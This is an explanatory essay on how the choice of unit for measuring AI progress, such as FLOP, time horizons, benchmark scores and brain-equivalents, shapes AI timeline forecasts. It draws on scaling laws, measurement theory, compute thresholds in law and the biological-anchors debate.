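# Units of AI progress and how they shape forecasting disputes

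## What a unit does in a forecast

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as writing software without human help or matching human experts in most fields. Governments consult them when planning regulation, and investors when deciding how much to spend on computing hardware. The published dates vary widely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, lists several for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the term. A combination of prediction platforms gave even odds of reaching it by 2030.

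Part of this spread comes from disagreement about evidence, and part comes from the quantity in which a forecaster chooses to count. Nobody has an instrument that reads off how capable an AI system is, as a thermometer reads off temperature. Forecasters therefore pick something that they can count or estimate, and state in it how far AI has come and how far it has to go. That quantity is the unit of progress. Six are in common use. ("Model" in the table, as elsewhere in the field, means a trained AI system.)

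| Unit | What it counts | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP | Floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer; a model's training compute is the total FLOP spent on training it | Input |
| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, relative to a reference year's algorithms | Input |
| Researcher-year | The work one human researcher does in a year, whether people or AI systems do it | Input |
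| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right | Output |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time | Output |
| Brain-equivalent | The amount of computation that, in a forecaster's judgment, matches what a human brain does | Comparison with humans |

Inputs go into making an AI system, and outputs are what the finished system can do. The division isn't quite clean, since a time horizon is an output measured by how long tasks take human workers, and a brain-equivalent is an amount of FLOP defined relative to the human brain.

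### Trend, threshold and rule

A forecast in any of these units combines a past trend in the unit, a threshold in the same unit, and a rule that links the threshold to something people care about.

A forecast by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, clearly illustrates all three. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks and recorded which of the tasks AI models could complete. The trend was that the models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. The threshold was 167 hours, a month of working time, and the rule was that a model with that horizon could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, and their extrapolation reached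 the threshold between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The three parts are not equally well supported by evidence. For the trend, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They had no such interval for the rule, which holds only if success on tidy, automatically scored tasks carries over to ordinary software work. They made their conclusion conditional on that assumption.

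A forecast can also have a good trend but hardly any rule for which value on it would mark the predicted event. The AI Futures Project describes one based on revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually, which would bring them to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The arithmetic is sound, but the group points out that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate that general AI had arrived. In its own method, the group extends METR's time-horizon trend, with corrections, and then guesses which horizon would let an AI replace a project's entire coding staff.

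Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, objects that the guess involved in choosing a threshold too easily goes unnoticed. Forecasters set a threshold and extend the trend to it, whether they measure progress in compute or time horizons. Lewis thinks this is fine in itself, but the choice of threshold connects the graph to the world. A forecaster who claims only to be extending a trend in its own terms has put off the hard question of what reaching the threshold would mean in practice.

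Under a steady exponential trend, a badly chosen threshold shifts the forecast date only a little. According to Lewis, the AI Futures forecasters try thresholds from about 3 to about 125 years of work, measured by the 80%-success time horizon. Those ends differ by a factor of about 42, but that is only 5.4 doublings, or a little over three years at seven months each. This holds only if every doubling takes as long as the one before. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa examines the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a single parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier or harder, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. A graph of doublings cannot by itself show whether each one is as big a step as the last, and Kwa suspects that nobody has defined the time horizon well enough to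 pin the parameter down.

### Better, as big a step as, twice as

The vocabulary for such questions comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured and did not reach agreement. S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far the numbers on a scale can be changed without losing the information they carry.

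An ordinal scale records only order, so it can support the claim that one thing is better than another but not a claim about how much better. The standard example is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. Renumbering the ten minerals 1, 2, 3, 50, 51 and so on would lose no information, because the numbers only record which mineral is harder. This is an order-preserving change of scale, which keeps every ranking but may stretch or shrink the gaps.

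On an interval scale, the gaps between values are also meaningful. The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is as big as the step from 30 to 40, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Fewer changes are permitted here, since one can only multiply all values by a positive constant and add another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios between values are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, so the apparent factor of two disappears.

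A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Kelvin is a ratio scale for temperature because it starts at absolute zero. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one is about a tenth hotter.

Several of the AI units are ratio scales for what they directly measure. FLOP, working hours and researcher-years all have true zeros, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. Even a benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of questions a model got right. The ratios become unreliable when the number is used as a measure of capability. Lewis describes two steps, from the score to what the test measures, and from there to what people care about. Both steps usually preserve order. Someone who gets six out of ten answers right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody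 would conclude that they are 50 percent better.

Some measures aim directly at an interval scale of capability. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies Stevens's types to AI and gives, as a hypothetical example of an interval scale, a capability score from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The best-known measure of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the fit assumes an S-shaped curve between capability and benchmark score. The gaps on such an index are only as trustworthy as that assumption.

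### Four models, three verdicts

A small invented example shows how much the scale can do. Suppose a company releases one model a year for four years, with time horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Suppose too that a model with horizon *h* succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability

h / (h + t).

A model whose horizon *h* equals the task's length *t* then succeeds half the time, as the definition requires. The formula, *h*/(*h* + *t*), is a simple case of the curve that Kwa and colleagues fit to real models, which gives the probability of success as σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function and β is a slope. The two are equal when β is 1 and the logarithms are natural. On a test of only one-hour tasks, the four models score 20, 50, 80 and 94 percent.

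| Model | Time horizon | Hours gained | Doublings gained | Score on one-hour tasks | Points gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 15 minutes | – | – | 20% | – |
| Year 2 | 1 hour | 0.75 | 2 | 50% | 30 |
| Year 3 | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 80% | 30 |
| Year 4 | 16 hours | 12 | 2 | 94% | 14 |

The same four models show accelerating progress when their horizons are measured in hours, with each year's gain four times the last, and steady progress when measured in doublings. Their benchmark scores show two good years and then a slowdown, which a fifth model with a horizon of 64 hours would seem to confirm by adding only four more points. Each measure can be converted into the others by an order-preserving change of scale.

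The trend in percentage points also depends on how hard the tasks are. If the test consists of sixteen-hour tasks, the same models score about 1.5, 6, 20 and 50 percent, and their yearly gains now increase, from roughly 4 points to 14 and then 30. The difficulty a benchmark's designer chooses therefore determines when progress on it seems to take off and when it seems to stall.

The choice of unit affects the forecast. If forecasters each extend the latest year's pace in a straight line to the 167-hour threshold, their dates depend on the unit they use. In doublings, the threshold is 3.4 doublings beyond the fourth model, which takes about 1.7 years at two doublings a year. In hours, it is 151 hours away, which takes more than twelve years at the latest gain of 12 hours a year. In percentage points, a 167-hour horizon corresponds to 99.4 percent on the one-hour test, about five points above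 the fourth model, which takes under five months at 14 points a year. Few people would extend a straight line into a ceiling at 100 percent, so the last figure is something of a caricature, but the gap between 1.7 and twelve years is not. If the forecasters knew the true future path, they would all name the same date, because changing the unit doesn't change when the threshold is crossed. They differ because each expects progress to stay linear in their own unit.

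### How much of the verdict belongs to the axis

People plot benchmark scores over time, then look for speed-ups, interpret slopes and extend trends. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka Vaintrob argues that this arithmetic has no real meaning unless the scores have natural units, which most lack. The typical benchmark is a mixed set of tasks with a rule for combining the results. Its score can roughly rank models and mark milestones, but it is a poor basis for saying that progress is slowing or that AI is more than halfway to superhuman coding.

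Vaintrob's main example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems that are hard for most people. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last one, it has solved 60 more problems. That could mean that a new training method has sharply improved mathematical ability, or that the model picked up one skill that 60 fairly similar problems happened to require. Telling the two apart requires looking at the problems, and Vaintrob observes that by then the benchmark is no longer working as a quantitative measure and has become a collection of test cases. Vaintrob described the post as unvetted and claimed no background in benchmarking, but the argument rests on how such tests add up their results and takes little expertise to check.

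Lewis takes the complaint further, and the two part ways over time horizons. Vaintrob is fairly relaxed about them, along with studies of how much faster people work with AI, because they estimate real quantities. Lewis replies that a real quantity can still be a bent measure of capability. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, was 293 minutes, and for its successor Opus 4.6 it was 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, one version update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this may be a cheap shot, since at an 80 percent success rate the same update comes to only about 40 percent of everything before it. Any steady exponential produces similar comparisons sooner or later, though. (The two critics are not independent voices: Vaintrob is a researcher at Forethought,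 and Lewis wrote the essay as a contractor there and thanks Vaintrob for comments.)

Lewis's essay describes a real case similar to the invented example. The ECI has risen in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizons have curved upward. Lewis argues that the two show nearly the same trend on different scales, because the logarithm of the time horizon tracks the ECI fairly well.

Doublings of an AI time horizon are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared this with how long it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30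 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their difficulty scale depends on a logistic curve of its own, so it does not reveal the true size of the steps either.

Two capability scales can rank models almost identically and still differ on how far apart the models are. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes a price index for AI services that adjusts for each model's capability. An audit had flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the index's capability scale. Refitting the scale without those six barely changed the order of 496 models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new estimates, but it did change the spacing between models, which the price index depends on.

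For some purposes the right unit is clear. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often choose metrics because they rank models accurately, without requiring the gaps between models to mean anything. They describe two software engineers for whom the gaps do mean something. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish at a tolerable error rate. Given the four invented models and one-hour tasks, the last upgrade mattered less than the one before to the engineer who checks regularly, but more to the engineer who delegates long tasks.

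Some claims hold under any order-preserving change of scale. If a new model is no better than the last, no such change can turn the flat stretch into a rise, so "progress has stopped" depends less on the choice of unit than "progress has slowed". Rankings of models, the dates on which they passed a given score, and the lags between them also stay the same. If a cheap model today matches the score that the best model had nine months ago, the lag is nine months whether one plots the scores as percentages, hours or doublings. Vaintrob counts lag comparisons among the better uses of benchmarks, but cautions that catching up means little on a saturated test, where the leading models all score too close to the top for the test to separate them.

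## Counting operations: FLOP and brain-equivalents

FLOP is attractive for forecasts that span decades because training compute has no upper limit, so it cannot saturate as a test does. Inferring ability from FLOP requires a law that connects compute to performance and some agreement about which operations to count.

### How to count a training run

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward costs about four more. Hence the usual formula:

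training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and read about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Most leading developers no longer publish either number, so outsiders make estimates from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 95 days at full speed would come to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other and average perhaps a third of their peak speed.

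Outsiders sometimes know neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. In such cases, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some language models from their benchmark scores for its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. That is reasonable for counting models, but a chart of ability against compute that includes these estimates is partly circular.

### What the count leaves out

A FLOP is one operation on numbers of some precision, but a FLOP count doesn't record which precision. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) rates Nvidia's H800 chip at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 for 8-bit ones, so the same chip produces about 50% more FLOP if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the gap is about 4.4-fold, according to a reply by Vladimir Nesov in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's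 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Careful comparisons fix the precision beforehand, as *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) did by counting everything at 16 bits to match GPT-4's training.

Chips also have to fetch the numbers they work on, and memory speed often limits them before arithmetic does, particularly when a trained model is serving users. Epoch AI's index of capacity for inference (running a trained model) accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) conclude in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much faster than FLOP/s suggests.

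The count also doesn't measure how well a developer used the operations. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two of the company's language models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training them took similar amounts of computation, 5.0 × 10^23 and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on a broad exam of school and university subjects.

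The compute figure quoted for a model usually covers its final training run and leaves out experiments, failed attempts, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The final runs' share of FLOP was probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently. The quoted figure can fall while total compute rises. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but probably more compute in total once experiments are included.

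None of this covers the compute used to run a model. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Since late 2024, developers have sold models that reason at length before answering, so performance now also depends on operations performed after training, which a forecast in training compute leaves out.

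### The largest runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced at any given time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a rise of about 10,000-fold in all. The 90 percent interval for the annual rate is fourfold to sixfold, and after five years of growth the two ends of that range differ by a factor of almost eight.

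The best recent figures for the size of the largest training runs come from the New York Times, as cited in *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026). They put GPT-1 (2018) at 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10^19) and GPT-6 Astra (2026) at nearly 10^27. That is about ninefold growth a year on average, but most of it came early. Since GPT-4, which used 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, the compute used to train OpenAI's flagship models has grown only about threefold a year, well below Epoch AI's trend. Transformer attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and to companies finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and considers it temporary.

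In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, attributes the statement to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, counted in 8-bit operations, and lowered the estimate in response, partly by assuming 16-bit training instead. Even an informed outsider therefore could not tell how much of the error was about the model and how much was about the unit. Nesov also points out that McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models, so the very largest may have used more.

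### The price of halving an error

Forecasters trust compute because of scaling laws, which are regularities between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts. It is the average of −ln *p* over all predicted tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often restate loss as perplexity, e^loss, which is the number of equally likely options the model is in effect guessing among. A loss of 3 corresponds to about 20 options.

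In 2020 Jared Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of compute, with a very small exponent:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Hoffmann and colleagues refined the law in the Chinchilla paper. With *N* for parameters and *D* for training tokens, their fit was approximately

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is loss that no amount of compute removes, because ordinary text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss. A fixed FLOP budget fixes the product *N* × *D*, and the developer chooses how to split it between *N* and *D*. At the best split, the two terms shrink in proportion, and the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), which is −0.154. Halving it therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues give the same figure.

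Putting Chinchilla's size into the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Ninety times the compute, about two and a half times what GPT-4 took, would cut the reducible part to roughly 0.12. The total loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.81, and the perplexity from about 7.0 to 6.1. The same improvement would therefore be a halving of the reducible loss but only a six percent drop in the total.

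Fogelson and colleagues connect the loss to mistakes on a task. If an answer needs *T* correct tokens in a row and the model's reducible loss on each is *L*, its chance of getting them all right is e^(−*LT*). When *LT* is small, the error rate is roughly *LT*, so halving the loss halves the errors. Cutting errors tenfold, from one failure in ten to one in a hundred, takes about three million times the compute. The derivation treats tokens as independent, and it is a guide to how the error rate changes with loss, not to the error rate itself. With Chinchilla's average loss on general text, the formula would give practically no chance of a correct hundred-token answer. Still, it explains why multiplying compute by a given factor tends to cut the error rate by a constant factor.

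### Ord's objection to the logarithmic axis

Scaling charts usually show compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks these charts make the technology look better than it is. His example in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) is a pair of OpenAI charts for its o1 model, on which accuracy in a mathematics competition rises in a roughly straight line as compute grows. On an ordinary axis, the same points would show steeply diminishing returns, because each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute needed by a constant factor. Computer scientists normally take that pattern as a sign that a method is close to brute force. The GPT series shows the same pattern. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so each clear improvement took about 70 times more compute than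 the last.

Under the 2020 scaling law, if accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, compute must grow as the twentieth power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

One published estimate says that halving a language model's error takes a million times more compute, and another says 90 times. The gap comes mostly from what counts as error. Ord halves the total loss, while Fogelson and colleagues halve only the part above the floor. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because the loss cannot fall below 1.69. This floor also makes the Chinchilla curve bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and subtracting it straightens the line. Ord reads the bend as still worse scaling. Measured by perplexity, the million-fold increase in compute, which took the loss from 6 to 3,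 narrowed about 400 options to 20. The 2020 paper measured compute in petaFLOP/s-days (10^15 FLOP/s for a day), so the increase ended at only around 10^19 FLOP, about half of what GPT-1 took.

Ord's number therefore looks severe partly because of its unit. The rising bills don't depend on the unit, and Ord's argument holds up best when stated in money. Epoch AI finds that training costs for frontier models are rising 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys is rising about 1.5-fold. Together these account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. At that pace, a 90-fold increase takes 2.8 years. If spending stopped growing and only the chips improved, it would take more than eleven. Better algorithms would shorten both times. A logarithmic axis is right for dating progress while budgets grow exponentially, but it hides how much the dates depend on that growth. One source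 of growth may run out soon. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense.

Ord's own essay contains some of the best replies to his argument. Companies had a lot of room to raise spending, and a system that could replace much of human labor would repay enormous costs. The value of AI may also rise much faster than any technical measure of quality. Ord concludes that progress has been impressive per year but not per dollar. Another reply is that Epoch AI finds the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so an ability that was very expensive to reach becomes cheap soon afterward. Ord does not dispute the gains from better algorithms, but thinks they lower the constant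 in front of the curve without changing its steepness. That is correct, but a constant that shrinks several-fold every year matters a great deal for forecasting dates.

A stronger defense of the logarithmic axis is that it is the natural scale of ability. Fogelson and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's capability index is roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, as they would expect from their argument about error rates. But the index is built on an assumed S-shaped curve, and even if equal steps on it are equal steps in ability, each step still takes a constant multiple of the compute used for the last. Ord and the defenders agree about that but disagree about whether the next step is worth the compute, which the choice of axis can't settle.

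Ord has since made the same point about other kinds of compute. One essay in Ord, *The Scaling Series*, covers charts of the compute models use to answer questions. These charts also have logarithmic axes, and Ord calls them potentially "highly misleading". Another essay covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. By October 2025, Ord estimated, companies had scaled this up about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. A second million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. A chart of relative growth in reinforcement learning alone would not show this difference in cost.

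### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers adopted FLOP as a measure because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold.

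These rules share the limitations of the operation count. None of the three texts specifies a numerical precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same chips for the same time moves closer to the threshold without necessarily building a stronger model. The total also depends on what counts as training. California's includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which a rule limited to the initial run would exclude.

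A fixed threshold also loses its meaning as developers learn to do more with each operation. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 FLOP, including some at the frontier. backslashN saw this as bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon come from clusters too small to watch. Nesov was less alarmed, reasoning that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods found since then save a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. These are guesses about secret models, but even Nesov's optimistic reading leaves almost no margin above the threshold lawmakers set three years earlier.

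Some people in the industry now prefer to measure the result of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. No laboratory would cross a limit until it could monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan was lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Loss reflects better algorithms and data, which a FLOP count leaves out. Kaplan cautions, however, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A FLOP total can at least include that stage.

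### The brain as a yardstick

Despite its gaps, FLOP offers a possible comparison with the human brain, which no benchmark does. The brain is the one kind of system that everybody agrees is generally intelligent. If it does the equivalent of some number of operations per second, a forecaster can ask when machines will match it. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec did this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he put the brain at about 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010.

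The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the brain's total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

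Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and put less than a 10 percent chance on needing more than 10^21. Both estimates assume the right software, which Carlsmith said might be very hard to create. Neurons don't perform floating-point arithmetic, so these figures are judgments about how much arithmetic would be enough to imitate what neurons do, not measurements of operations in the brain.

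A brain-equivalent in this sense is a rate, so it bears on running an AI system. Turning it into training compute takes another assumption, about how long the learning lasts. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that gives

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used such quantities to forecast transformative AI (TAI) in the draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Cotra defined TAI as AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and used biology to make several estimates of the compute needed to train it with the algorithms of 2020.

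The lowest estimate is the lifetime of learning above, 10^24 FLOP, which Cotra adjusted upward because an early machine would probably learn less efficiently than a child. The highest is the compute used by evolution, 10^41 FLOP, which assumes that all the animals alive at any moment together performed about 10^25 FLOP/s over the roughly 10^16 seconds since nervous systems appeared. Other estimates fall in between and assume an artificial neural network that needs about as much compute to run as a brain does. They vary with how long a stretch of experience the network needs for each lesson, from under a minute to around a year. Another estimate uses the number of bytes in the human genome as the number of parameters to learn.

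Cotra gave 5 percent of the weight to the lifetime anchor, 65 percent to the three neural-network anchors together, 10 percent each to the genome and evolution anchors, and the last 10 percent to the possibility that none of them would be enough. She combined these weights with projections of cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending to get a median date of around 2050.

The spread between the anchors is easier to see as dates. The table shows when the largest run would reach each amount, starting from 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and ignoring better algorithms. In one column, the fivefold yearly growth estimated by Epoch AI continues. In the other, spending stays flat and only the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar continues.

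| Threshold | FLOP | At 5× a year | At 1.49× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lifetime, brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 | Passed by 2020 | Passed by 2020 |
| One lifetime, brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | Passed by 2023 | Passed by 2023 |
| One lifetime, brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | Passed in 2025 | Passed in 2025 |
| One lifetime, brain at 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 | About 2031 | About 2044 |
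| All of evolution | 10^41 | About 2047 | About 2107 |

The first three dates follow from the estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 and from xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model above 10^26. Varying the brain estimate across Carlsmith's central range moves the date by about five years, and replacing the lifetime anchor with the evolution anchor moves it by decades. The fivefold column is also optimistic about the evolution anchor, since two more decades of costs rising 3.5-fold a year would multiply them by tens of billions. All of these thresholds are in FLOP, but the forecast depends mostly on the choice of anchor.

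### The trick that never works

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked forecasts based on the computation used by the brain or evolution. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) called the method a trick that never works. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts is no guide to when human-level AI will arrive, and Yudkowsky thought the same was true of computation. He argued that the compute a mind needs depends on its algorithm, which was unknown in 2021. Estimates for the brain or evolution therefore provide very little information about the first AI system that works, which would probably use methods not yet invented. Yudkowsky cited Moravec's forecast as a cautionary precedent and noted that forecasts of this kind tend to predict AI about thirty years after their publication, as Cotra's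 did.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He defended the anchors as a way to set loose bounds rather than to name a year, and in particular as a challenge to people who were confident that transformative AI was more than a century away. He argued that this confidence was hard to justify if compute on the scale of the larger anchors would probably be enough even with uninspired methods, and if companies could afford that much compute within decades.

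The reply is a large concession, because a loose upper bound is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that AI might come much sooner by a better route, and Yudkowsky did lean toward a date before 2050. The two sides still disagreed about how much weight the middle of the distribution deserved, because Cotra's median of 2050 looked like a prediction however its defenders described it. The energy comparison is also less damaging than it first appears, because scaling laws relate compute to performance over many orders of magnitude and nothing similar relates watts to performance. But these laws describe only one family of methods, and they don't identify how much compute human-level performance requires.

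*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI from around 2050 to around 2040 and raised the probability of its arrival by 2036 from about 15 to 35 percent. One reason was that Cotra now thought AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the larger transformation, which made it more plausible that training on short tasks would suffice. Another was continued progress from making models larger. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s played no part in the change.

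As of 2026, both ends of the old distribution look like poor date estimates. Developers passed the raw lifetime figure with GPT-4 at the latest, without an economic transformation. GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times as much, and even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Epoch AI tested six models on its own real work tasks in November 2026. That counts against the unadjusted lifetime anchor, which Cotra never endorsed. The evolution anchor is now useful mainly for showing how far an upper bound can lie from anyone's forecast. The 2050 median looks late beside current forecasts such as Thomas Kwa's for METR, in which AI does 99 percent of AI research around 2032.

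This doesn't quite settle which anchor was closest, because Cotra's thresholds are measured in FLOP spent with 2020 algorithms, and 2026 training runs use better ones. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate Ord quotes from Epoch AI, one operation in 2026 would be equivalent to about 700 in 2020, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would count as about 7 × 10^29 on Cotra's scale.

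## Effective compute

Counting one operation in 2026 as 700 operations in 2020 is a conversion into effective compute, which adjusts a training run for the quality of its methods:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier.

Effective compute is physical compute times a multiplier for better methods. The multiplier is how many times more compute a reference year's methods would need to produce an equally good model. This lets forecasters measure the effects of bigger budgets and better methods in one unit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute this way but calls it a simplification that neglects many features of algorithmic progress.

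### Finding the multiplier

Researchers work out the multiplier by comparison, because they can't read it off a chip or a training log. They pick a reference method and a level of performance, such as a test score, then find how much compute the reference method and the new method each need to reach that level. The multiplier is the reference method's compute divided by the new method's.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute multiplier as a function, *f*(*C*), of the amount of compute *C* that the old method uses. The new method matches the old one's performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). Most other estimates use a single number for *f*.

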